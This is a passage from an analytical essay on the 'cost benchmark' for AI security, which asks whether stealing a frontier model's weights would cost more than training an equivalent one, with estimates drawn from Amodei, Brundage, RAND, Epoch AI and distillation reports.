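# Comparing the Cost of Stealing an AI Model with the Cost of Training One as a Test of Security

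## What the test says and where it comes from

An AI company that keeps its most advanced models to itself has to decide how much protection they need. Under one proposed test, its security is good enough if an attacker would have to spend more to steal a model than to train an equally capable one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described meeting this test as a goal of his company in August 2023, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argued for a stricter form of it in 2025. The test has no settled name and is called "the cost benchmark" here.

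### What a thief gains and what a thief still pays

A large language model, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, thousands of specialised chips process enormous quantities of text, and software adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model, given enough computing power and the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights.

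A thief can make a perfect copy of a model's weights while the owner keeps the original and may notice nothing. Once a copy has spread, nobody can recall it. VentureBeat recounts that Meta lost control of its first Llama model this way when the weights leaked in March 2023. The weights also take up little storage for what they cost to produce. Nova DasSarma, then Anthropic's lead systems architect, told the careers charity 80,000 Hours in 2022 that a couple of gigabytes of weights could cost millions of dollars to produce. By late 2023 Claude's weights filled a file on the scale of a terabyte, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file".

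The research organisation RAND (2024) says weights are attractive to steal because producing them takes computing power, training data (rumoured to be more than ten terabytes for OpenAI's GPT-4) and many improvements to the training method. A thief needs none of these and avoids the cost of training, which RAND cites as $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's first author, points out in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025) that such figures leave out talent and infrastructure, so the real saving is probably much larger. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) names the weights after the last stage of training as an attacker's most likely immediate target.

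The thief still has to run the model. RAND put the computation at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of a word). At that price, the $78 million reported for GPT-4's training would buy more than fifteen trillion tokens, so running costs look trivial. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a future in which training stays at about the GPT-4 level but the computation behind each answer grows a hundredfold. A thief who wanted to use the model on the scale of today's leading products would then spend far more on running it than its owner had spent on training it.

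How much running costs matter depends on what the thief wants to do with the model. Someone who wants a few thousand answers about how to build a weapon pays almost nothing for them. Someone who wants to compete with the original developer needs data centres. In a short online post on the motives for stealing weights, Dave Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could match OpenAI's prices without OpenAI's stock of chips and economies of scale. He also expects a thief to learn little about AI research from the weights alone. Running costs largely cancel out of the cost benchmark, because an actor that trained its own equivalent model would have to pay them too. They reduce the value of having the model but hardly affect the choice between stealing and training it.

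### Amodei's answer in August 2023

In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether Anthropic's security at the time could keep a dedicated state attacker from getting the weights of Claude 2, then the company's current model. Amodei replied that it depended on how dedicated the attacker was. He said Anthropic's head of security, who had earlier worked on the security of the Chrome browser, liked to ask how much a successful attack on Anthropic would cost. Amodei declined to discuss his own estimate because doing so would invite attempts, but he said one of the company's goals was to make a successful attack more expensive than it would be to "just train your own model".

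Amodei immediately added that reaching the goal would not guarantee anything, because training takes talent as well as money. He left the sentence unfinished, but he apparently meant that a government with plenty of money and no team able to train such a model might still choose theft, even if theft were more expensive. He also said that an attack carries risks, does diplomatic harm, and uses up some of the "very sparse resources" that states have for such operations. In his account, these burdens help the defender because the attacker bears them in addition to the money spent.

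He then admitted that Anthropic had not yet reached the goal, although he thought its security was very good for a company of about 150 people. He also admitted that if a state made stealing the weights its top priority, "they would succeed."

Later in the conversation, Patel guessed that the leading models of the day had cost about $100 million, and Amodei accepted that as the right general order of magnitude. Together, these answers mean that in mid-2023 a theft would have had to cost an attacker on the order of $100 million or more to meet the goal. By Amodei's own account it would have cost less, though nobody outside the company could tell how much less.

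The goal also came from a remark in an interview, and no written commitment backed it. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published two weeks before the interview, calls for protection far beyond ordinary commercial practice. It recommends specific controls, such as requiring a colleague's approval for access to critical systems, but contains no cost benchmark.

### Brundage's stricter version

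Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), argues against the view that nobody can protect AI systems from capable state attackers, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worth it. He accepts most of the reasons for this view. Attackers have many ways in and need to succeed only once, and some have very large budgets. Stuxnet, the cyberattack the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Strict security also annoys researchers and delays products, and a company that adopts it alone may fall behind its competitors.

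Brundage still concludes that good software and hardware design could make the cost of stealing AI systems "much greater than the costs of recreating them". That is more than Amodei asked for, though Brundage does not say how many times greater. Some margin is useful because both costs are estimates, and a company that passes by five per cent may fail once somebody revises either figure.

He is optimistic about protecting the weights but little else, and his first reason is their size. His cautious guess is that companies will need to protect models with a trillion parameters (a parameter is a single weight), which take up a few terabytes. Engineers can limit how fast data leaves a data centre. At two bytes per parameter, such a model is two terabytes, and copying it out over a connection capped at one megabyte per second would take about 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice.

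Access to the weights matters as much as their size. Almost no one who uses a model, including most of the researchers who work on it, needs to read the weights directly. An interface can let them send the model questions, and sometimes train it further, without releasing the file. RAND chose to concentrate on weights for much the same reason. Brundage compares weights to the private keys that underpin encryption on the internet. Some of those keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their holders routinely keep them safe while billions of people rely on them every day.

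Most algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods that make training cheaper or models better, are harder to protect than a model's weights. An employee can memorize one and pass it on in a sentence or two, and many colleagues need to know it to do their work. Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of them would cost too much. Amodei had similarly told Patel that some of these secrets amount to a one-line equation, and that the best defence is to limit how many people know each one. A rival that learns the methods can train an equivalent model for less, so leaks make the cost test easier to pass without making the weights any safer.

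Brundage also considers the objection that weights are hardly worth guarding. According to popular accounts, the Chinese company DeepSeek reproduced the abilities of OpenAI's o1 model for a few million dollars. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers, a technique called distillation. Brundage replies that DeepSeek's total costs were far higher than that figure and that its model still trailed OpenAI's best. He expects that some weights will always be worth protecting, because they cost billions or because their owner trained them on sensitive data. This is a good reason to develop ways to protect weights, but it doesn't show that any particular model is worth protecting.

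The essay offers at most suggestive evidence that companies can meet the benchmark. Brundage's most direct precedent is nuclear weapons, where heavy spending on security has made it more cost-effective for a country to build its own bomb than to steal one. The comparison is imperfect because a deployed AI model, unlike a warhead, may receive millions of queries a day. For AI, he offers what he calls a very rough sketch: weights that cannot leave the data centre unless several people approve, cables that pass only expected kinds of traffic, armed guards, and repeated break-in tests by well-funded teams. One of the main components, confidential computing (chip features that shield data even while the chip is working on it), did not yet scale to full-size models when he wrote. The benchmark was also getting harder to meet, since Brundage expected training runs to cost more than Stuxnet soon,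 if they did not already. A company with such a model would have to make stealing it cost more than one of the most elaborate cyberattacks on record.

### The test as an inequality

Write A for the attack cost, which is what an attacker should expect to spend to obtain the weights, counting failed attempts. If each attempt costs $20 million and one in five succeeds, A is $100 million. Write R for the replication cost, which is what that attacker would have to spend today to train a model of equal ability. The cost benchmark is then

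A > R

Brundage's version requires A to be much greater than R. Here A covers only the direct expense of the operation, and the diplomatic costs and scarce state resources that Amodei mentions are additional.

Both quantities depend on who the attacker is. A foreign intelligence service can break in more cheaply than a criminal gang can, and RAND sorts attackers into five classes for this reason. R varies even more, because an established AI company already has chips and experienced staff, while a government starting from nothing has to acquire both. Amodei's caveat about talent is a point about R. If an attacker cannot hire the right people at any price, R has no finite value, and no level of security will satisfy the inequality. A company with the same security can therefore pass the test against one attacker and fail it against another.

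Where the inequality holds, a rational buyer of the ability would rather train than steal, whatever the ability's value V to that buyer. If V is less than R, neither training nor theft pays. If V is more than R, training pays, and it pays better than theft. The argument applies only to a buyer who can train a model, wants the ability rather than this particular copy of the model, and chooses by cost.

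A state could still steal a model because it decides to pay more than it has to, misjudges the costs, or gets lucky on its first attempt. In one of the 80,000 Hours interviews, the host, Rob Wiblin, suggested to Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, that an enormous security effort might raise the cost of stealing a model to a billion dollars, which would still be "peanuts" to China. Karnofsky disagreed, saying that people have chances to botch an operation that difficult, and that every failure delays the attacker by months, during which the defender may build something better. He also distinguished between being able to steal a model and being able to steal it without getting caught.

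Wiblin is right that large states could afford to steal a model, but the benchmark only requires that training an equivalent one cost less. The delays and risks Karnofsky describes make theft even less attractive by comparison.

### Older measures of the cost of an attack

Computer security had cost-based measures long before language models existed. By the mid-1970s, computer scientists had borrowed the idea of a "work factor" from physical security. The work factor is the cost of getting around a protection, which the designer compares with the resources of a likely attacker. A four-letter password has 456,976 possibilities, which may be enough to stop someone typing each guess at a terminal but not a computer that tries a million a second. However, most intruders look for a mistake in the system instead of trying every key, and nobody can reliably say how long that search will take. The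 same problem makes A hard to estimate.

Stuart Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, defined the "cost to break" of a system as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. He proposed measuring it with rewards. If a company offers $50,000 for every new flaw and repairs each one until the reports stop, it can claim that breaking its product costs at least $50,000. Schechter compared this cost with what an attacker could gain. A system that nobody can break for less than $1,000 is strong enough to protect $100 from someone who is after money. He added in a footnote that this fails if the attacker can spread the cost over ten or more thefts.

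Schechter and Smith, in *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (2003), worked that exception into a model. A thief finds one flaw in a widely used product and robs its users one after another until the defenders discover the flaw. Let p be the chance that a robbery succeeds, L the loot, c the chance of conviction, F the penalty in dollars, and d the chance that each use exposes the flaw. If all the victims are alike, the flaw is worth

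E = (pL − cF) / d

to the thief, and theft stops paying once finding the flaw costs more than E. With p at 50 per cent, L at $1 million, c at 5 per cent, F at $2 million and d at 25 per cent, E comes to $1.6 million. Doubling the chance of exposure halves it. An organisation that looks only at its own loot will therefore underestimate what a thief would pay for a way in. The lesson carries over to AI companies, which often run some of the same software. An attacker who can use one flaw against three of them needs to recover only part of its cost from each, and A for any one of them is lower than it looks.

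Schechter and Smith assume that thieves are rational, meaning that they do not mount attacks on which they expect to lose money, and they exclude terrorists for that reason. The cost benchmark needs a similar assumption, but it compares the cost of theft with the price of a substitute instead of the value of what is stolen, so it can give a very different answer. Suppose a state has $5 billion to spend and a certain model's abilities are worth $2 billion to it. It could steal the weights for $300 million or train an equivalent for $200 million. The protection is inadequate by the work factor, because the state can easily afford the attack. It is also inadequate by the cost to break, because the theft would bring a gain of $1.7 billion. But it meets the cost benchmark, because training an equivalent costs $100 million less than stealing the weights.

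In such a case the benchmark is by far the easiest of the three to meet, and it gives correspondingly less protection, because the state still gets the ability for $200 million. Its practical advantage is that the developer has to estimate only what a foreign government would pay to train a model, not what the model is worth to that government, which nobody knows. Chips, electricity and engineers at least have market prices.

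## Estimating what it would cost to train an equivalent model

Two careful analysts can produce estimates of R for the same model that differ by a factor of thirty. One may count only the last stage of training while the other includes all the research behind it, or they may make different assumptions about who would train the equivalent model, such as a rival AI company or a government that owns no chips. An estimate of R that is too low makes weak security look adequate.

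### What to count

Press reports of what a model cost usually count only the final training run, the long computation that produces the model a company releases. Before that run, the company tests ideas at smaller scale, generates artificial training data and trains models it never releases. It also pays the researchers who do this work.

The final run is the easiest part to price. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula with four inputs:

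cost = C / (F × u × 3,600) × p

C is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, F is the theoretical maximum number one chip can perform per second, u is the fraction of that maximum the run achieves, and p is the price of one chip for one hour. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. If Moonshot used Nvidia's H800 chip, which can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, and if u was 25 per cent and p was $2, the run took 6.5 million chip-hours and cost $13 million. Denain and Wu consider values of u from 15 to 35 per cent and prices from $1.50 to $3.00 plausible for most of a training run, which would put the cost between $7 million and $33 million.

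The price of an hour of computing depends on who owns the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) spreads the purchase price of the hardware over its useful life, charges each training run for the part it used up, and adds the electricity. GPT-4's final run cost $40 million by this method, and Gemini Ultra's cost $30 million. Cloud rental rates gave results about twice as high on average, which probably explains most of the gap between the paper's GPT-4 figure and the $78 million that RAND cites. The gap for Gemini Ultra is much larger, because RAND's figure is nearly $200 million. Google makes its own chips, so it pays no supplier's markup on them, and the chips had lost more than half their value by the time it trained Gemini Ultra.

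Buying the hardware costs far more than either method's estimate. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the chips and servers behind GPT-4 cost $800 million, twenty times the $40 million they attribute to the training run. An established AI company can reasonably use the $40 million figure, and an actor that can rent chips should use the rental price. An actor in neither position would need the full $800 million, although it would still own the hardware afterward. All of these figures are imprecise. For a model trained on ordinary AI chips, Cottier and colleagues expect their own estimate to be accurate only to within a factor of three or four.

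Staff are the other large expense. A companion summary, *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), breaks down the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B. Hardware accounted for 47–67 per cent, research staff for 29–49 per cent and energy for 2–6 per cent. The staff share includes company stock, and without it the range falls to 22–33 per cent. A government cannot offer such stock but would have to attract the same people some other way, so leaving it out would probably understate the government's costs.

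These shares are now more useful as a record of past costs than as a guide to current ones, because they depend on an assumption about experiments that looks too low. Cottier and colleagues assumed that all the computing behind a model, including experiments, was 1.2 to 4 times the final run. Denain and Wu have since found larger ratios. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and the final runs of the models it released took 9.6 per cent of that. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 per cent of Z.ai's $216 million. The three companies therefore spent about four to ten times as much on research computing as on final runs.

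The two sets of ratios don't measure quite the same thing. A company's yearly total includes basic research and abandoned models, and a rival trying to match one model could skip some of that work. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Even so, an R that leaves out experiments would be hard to defend. When reports put the cost of training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking model at $4.6 million, the company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the cost was hard to quantify because "a major part is research and experiments" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*).

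If experiments cost more than Cottier and colleagues assumed, staff may account for a smaller share than they found. Anthropic's budget gives a rough upper limit on staff costs. According to press figures that Epoch AI collected, the company spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion had all gone to researchers, staff would have cost about 70 cents for every dollar of training compute.

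### The price of a 2026 frontier model

Public estimates for individual models have not kept up with new releases. Epoch AI's May 2026 comparison of open and closed models gives no figure for the computation used to train GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most recent detailed estimate in dollars is for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI calculates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chip and cost $490 million at rental prices of around $2 an hour. A second calculation, based on the chips' loss of value plus electricity, gave the same result. But both calculations use the same count of chip-hours, which Epoch AI had to infer from vague public statements by xAI.

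*The price of the frontier*, by the writer Dror Poleg, charts training costs through July 2026 using Epoch AI's data. The most expensive single training run on the chart cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's, about the level Grok 4 had already reached. The chart can include only models whose costs someone has estimated, so the apparent plateau since mid-2025 probably reflects missing data.

Company budgets allow a rough estimate for 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or close to $40 billion a year. In 2025 about 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing bill went to training in the broad sense, which includes experiments. If that share has held, and if final runs account for a tenth of training spending as they did at OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic now spends about $2.4 billion a year on final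 runs. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the same shares give about $3 billion for final runs. Each company releases several models a year, so its largest single run probably costs about $1 billion, though these budgets are consistent with anything from $500 million to $2.5 billion. The least certain figure is the 10 per cent share for final runs, which comes from one company in 2024.

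Counting chips gives a similar figure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A training run that used 200,000 of them for three months would take about 440 million chip-hours and cost $880 million at $2 per chip-hour.

### Whose cost to estimate

The developer pays roughly a billion dollars for the final training run, but R, the cost to a particular attacker of training an equivalent model, can be higher or lower.

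A follower saves money because it knows what worked. Denain and Wu list several ways this knowledge spreads. Researchers publish and gossip, rivals study a model's behavior to infer how its developer built it, and sometimes learning that a thing is possible is enough. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) adds staff who change jobs, and gives two examples. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own versions within months. DeepSeek's version, R1, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with a very speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1.

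A starker example comes from Epoch AI, which scores models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of results from many benchmarks. Grok 4 scored 147.4 and took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Kimi K2.5 came out half a year later and scored 148.2 with about one eighty-sixth as much computation. Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was inefficient for its size, so GPT-5 makes a fairer comparison. It scored 150.0 with about eleven times the computation of K2.5. The figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, and models with equal scores on an index may not be equally capable at everything. Still, Grok 4's $490 million would have been far too high an estimate of R for a company like Moonshot in early 2026.

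Savings this large take time to become possible, and the newest models are harder to match. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' outputs. It concludes that they probably can't close the whole gap. The leaders also copy from their followers, and a follower that learned every secret of a new model on its release day would still need about three months for its own training run. Followers also still have to pay for research. If they didn't, final training runs should take a larger share of their research budgets than of OpenAI's. The share is larger at MiniMax but about the same at Z.ai, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

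Other actors pay more than the developer did because they lack something they need, such as advanced chips. US export controls limit which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, which can raise R through two terms in the cost formula. A buyer who has to go through smugglers or middlemen pays a higher p, and a buyer who settles for a permitted chip may get a lower u. The H800 matches the H100 in peak speed but has slower memory and slower connections between chips, so Denain and Wu assume a lower u for it. If controls raised the hourly price from $2 to $3 and cut u from 35 to 25 per cent, the cost of a run would slightly more than double. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody outside the companies concerned knows the real ones.

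Controls can also make a run impossible at any price. If a developer trains a model on 200,000 chips in three months, an actor that can get only 20,000 would need two and a half years for the same run, and the model would be badly out of date when it finished. For that actor, R has no useful finite value until it finds more chips or a method that needs less computation. Epoch AI mentions smuggling and renting through foreign clouds as ways around the controls, and the newsletter Interconnects reports hearing that Chinese companies have obtained meaningful amounts of training hardware by evading them. A developer should therefore be careful about assuming that the controls prevent a Chinese company from training an equivalent model. The controls do not change R for an attacker in a country they do not cover.

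Labour costs partly offset this. Epoch AI puts pay for junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, against $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. But high spending on staff does not guarantee a good team. In July 2026 Interconnects ranked Moonshot's newest model above Meta's, even though Meta has some of the largest cash flows in business history and Moonshot has raised very little by comparison. This supports Amodei's caveat about talent. If Meta cannot reliably get a leading model by spending more, a government with no AI industry should not expect to either, and its R may be much higher than the total for chips and salaries suggests.

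### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

The best-known cheap model shows how much these choices matter. In its technical report on DeepSeek-V3, the company gave $5.6 million as the cost of training. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report, point out that the figure covers the final run only. DeepSeek itself had said that it excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one ingredient of a method to see how much it contributed.)

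If DeepSeek's final training runs used the same share of research computing as those of the three companies Denain and Wu examined, all the computing used to develop V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimates that DeepSeek has spent well over $500 million on hardware in total, and puts its total capital spending on servers at around $1.6 billion.

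Each of these amounts could be the right R, depending on who is training the model. A company that already had DeepSeek's chips, staff and finished recipe could have made another V3 for about $5.6 million. One that had to rent chips and repeat the research would have needed tens of millions of dollars, plus salaries. The $500 million figure is closest to what an outsider would have had to pay to reach DeepSeek's position, though it overstates the cost of V3 alone, because the same machines also trained and ran DeepSeek's other models.

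If a company protecting a model as capable as V3 used the published figure as R, it would pass the cost benchmark once a theft cost more than $5.6 million. But a government starting without chips would still have found a $10 million theft far cheaper than training an equivalent model.

### Open-weight substitutes

An actor that can neither steal nor train a model may have a cheaper way to get similar ability. The price of the cheapest such alternative is the substitute cost, S. An actor's access barrier, the least it must pay to get the ability by any route, is the lowest of A, R and S. If stealing a model would cost $300 million, training an equivalent $1 billion and the best substitute $50 million, the access barrier is $50 million. The developer fails the cost benchmark, but an actor who cares only about cost has no reason to steal the model. If the substitute disappeared, theft would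 become the cheapest route.

Open-weight models are the most obvious substitutes. Anyone can download their weights for free, so for the abilities these models have, S is close to zero apart from the expense of running them. How well those abilities match the best available depends on the date and the task. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index from January to May 2026.

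Moonshot then announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July. Interconnects had considered the gap to be six to nine months and revised it to between three and five. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, wrote in August that K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 could do many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth in revenue. (In an agentic task, the model works through many steps on its own.)

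The gap is wider for cyber abilities, the area that worries governments most. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. Even a model that far behind can be good enough for an attacker. GLM 5.3 could turn a security fix for the Firefox browser into a working attack for roughly $1,000 after the fix was published but before it reached users. A criminal who wanted a model for that purpose had little reason to steal a better one.

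A frontier model usually has no open-weight equivalent on the day of its release, so this route gives no finite S for an actor that needs the best model available. Recently, equivalents have appeared three to seven months later. An actor that needs less may have a free substitute from the start. The developer therefore has to decide which of the model's abilities it is worried about before it can estimate S.

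### Distillation

Distillation is another possible substitute. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese companies of training their models on Claude's answers. Together they had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. They bought access through resellers that spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The companies focused mostly on coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

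Answers cost very little compared with training a model on them. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude, which would cost $1.5 million at a round price of $15 per million tokens. The evidence that distillation makes training less expensive is patchy. Epoch AI thinks it can cut the computation needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but probably not tenfold. For a model with a $1 billion final run, a fourfold saving would bring S to about $250 million, before any experiments.

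The copy is also worse than the original, which affects the estimate. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into smaller ones, they kept most of its performance in mathematics but lost more on a test of graduate-level science. R1 scored 97.3 per cent on the mathematics test and 71.5 per cent on the science test. A version with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3 and 62.1 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9 and 33.8 per cent. Small distilled models do badly at recalling facts, and their developers may have tuned them to do well on particular benchmarks. Reasoning that works across many kinds of task usually requires the model to learn by its own trial and error, which the follower must organise and pay for itself. A developer can also withhold its strongest model from the public, which leaves the follower without that model's answers to train on.

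Analysts disagree about how much distillation explains the strength of Chinese models. Anthropic writes that their progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. Interconnects argues from the quality of Kimi K3 that distillation can have contributed relatively little. Anthropic has good evidence of how much data the companies took, but little evidence of how much their models improved as a result. It also supports export controls and uses the episode to argue for them, reasoning that fewer chips mean less training and less distillation. If this is right, controls raise S as well as R. DeepSeek, the company whose low costs caused the most alarm, accounted for about 1% of the exchanges Anthropic counted.

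To estimate S, it may be enough to know that distillation is cheap, works best for narrow abilities and produces a model somewhat weaker than the original. S is low for an attacker who mainly wants a good coding assistant, but one who wants everything the original can do cannot get it through distillation alone, however much they spend.

### Stolen methods

Someone who steals a developer's methods still has to train a model, so this kind of theft lowers R. Such methods are what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights", and they include techniques that developers apply after the main phase of training. The researchers note that a thief with the weights has a working model immediately, while a thief with an insight has nothing to run but can use it in every model it trains from then on. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's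 judgements of its answers. An actor that had stolen this method before its inventors published it could have made each of its later language models much more useful.

How much a stolen insight lowers R depends on what the thief already has. A training recipe is worth little to a group without chips, data and engineers, although the group could sell it to someone better equipped. To a well-equipped rival, the recipe could be worth more than the final training run because it replaces experiments. OpenAI spent roughly $4.5 billion of its $5 billion research computing budget in 2024 on work other than final runs. A rival that obtained the conclusions of that work could have avoided much of the same expense.

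The RAND team's findings support Brundage's view that methods are harder to guard than weights. The team consulted twenty experts and catalogued 44 ways for insights to leak, including conference talks, conversations at parties and screens that a visitor can read. The experts rated attacks that work through people as highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker. The team accepts that a company might sensibly protect its weights two grades better than its insights. Such a company could lose its methods without noticing and keep using an estimate of R that was correct the year before. For the cost benchmark, this error would be on the safe side, since the company would hold its weights to a higher standard than the test requires. But the company would be wrong to assume that its rivals were still as far behind as the old R implied.

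### Three values of R for one model

The three cases here assume a frontier model whose final training run would cost $1 billion at rental prices, which is about the best guess for late 2026. In the low case, the actor is a leading AI company that owns its chips and knows the method. Its hardware costs half the rental price, as Cottier and colleagues found on average, and it needs few experiments. In the middle case, a capable company rents its chips and repeats part of the research, and its final run takes the same share of its research computing as MiniMax's did. In the high case, a state-backed newcomer repeats research with the same ratio of research computing to final-run computing as OpenAI had in 2024, and export controls double the price of all its computing.

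Staff costs add 40 per cent to the computing bill in each case, which corresponds to the lower end of the 2024 range. In the high case, the 40 per cent applies to the bill before chip controls double it, because those controls do not raise salaries. None of the cases includes distillation or open-weight models, which are counted under S.

R can exceed the high case, and it has no finite value for an actor that cannot recruit a competent team. The high case roughly covers a government that has to build its own data centre. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt centre at $38 billion. A centre housing 200,000 H100s would need about 0.3 gigawatts, so it would cost around $11 billion before any spending on research.

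If stealing the model would cost $2 billion, its developer passes the test against the leading AI company but fails it against the other two. A developer most worried about a state newcomer should therefore use the highest figure, even though the lowest is closest to what the developer itself would spend to retrain the model.

| Case | R | Actor | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0.8 billion | Leading AI company with its own chips and full knowledge of the method | $0.5 billion final run at owner's cost; experiments add 20 per cent; staff add 40 per cent |
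| Middle | $6 billion | Capable company that rents chips and repeats part of the research | $1 billion final run is 22.6 per cent of research computing, giving $4.4 billion; staff add 40 per cent |
| High | $25 billion | State-backed newcomer under export controls | $1 billion final run is 9.6 per cent of research computing, giving $10.4 billion; controls double this; staff add $4.2 billion |

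## Projecting the cost of training forward

The three values of R in the table describe late 2026 and will soon be out of date. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls each year because chips deliver more computation per dollar and better methods need less computation. Meanwhile, developers spend more on each new frontier model, so R for the newest model rises. The cost benchmark can therefore become easier for a company to meet for an older model and harder to meet for its newest one.

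### Cheaper computing

Let h be the factor by which the amount of computation a dollar buys grows in a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (November 2026 version) estimates h at 1.49 since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. The estimate is based on how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought in each quarter. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the average is a poor guide to any single year.

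The gain also goes first to whoever can buy the newest chips. An actor that rents pays the market price, which sometimes rises. In early September 2026 an hour on an H100 cost $3.28, 22 per cent more than a month before, according to figures from the trading platform Ornn published by the Korean news site iNews24. The H100 was four years old, and customers were apparently renting it because they could not get newer chips. The Chinese outlet TMTPost reported that the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand prices for Nvidia chips by 17 to 21 per cent from October. A training run of 440 million chip-hours costs $880 million at the $2 an hour assumed earlier and $1.4 billion at Ornn's September price. Large customers with long contracts probably pay less, but R went up that month for an actor without such a contract.

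### Better algorithms

Let a be the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, so that a = 3 means a developer needs a third as much computation as a year earlier to reach the same ability. Researchers can't observe a directly, so they infer it by comparing different models' training computation, performance and release dates.

The best-known estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the required computation halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That makes the yearly gain, *a*, about 2.7, with a range from 1.8 to 6.3. Most policy documents still rely on this estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round it to eight months and a threefold yearly gain, and the *International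 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the range as roughly two to six. Work on image recognition found a similar halving time of nine months, with an even wider interval.

The 2024 estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It stops in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, while much of the recent improvement has come from later stages. Its statistical model also assumed that every company had equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho calls this assumption clearly false and mentions a critic's calculation that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

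Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments to find where the gains had come from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computation. All of them together, including the switch to transformers from an older design called the LSTM, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Ho's 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain over the same period.

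Most of the gap closes if the gains depend on scale. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew as the training runs got larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the size of training runs in 2023 and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 per cent of that gain came from switching to transformers and from better balancing the size of a model with the amount of data. They extrapolated a long way, since the largest model they trained had 29 million parameters, and they did not test better data or post-training.

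If they are right, a constant value of a is a simplification that matters for R. An actor reproducing a fixed ability uses less computation every year, and so moves towards the scales at which these methods help less. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case:

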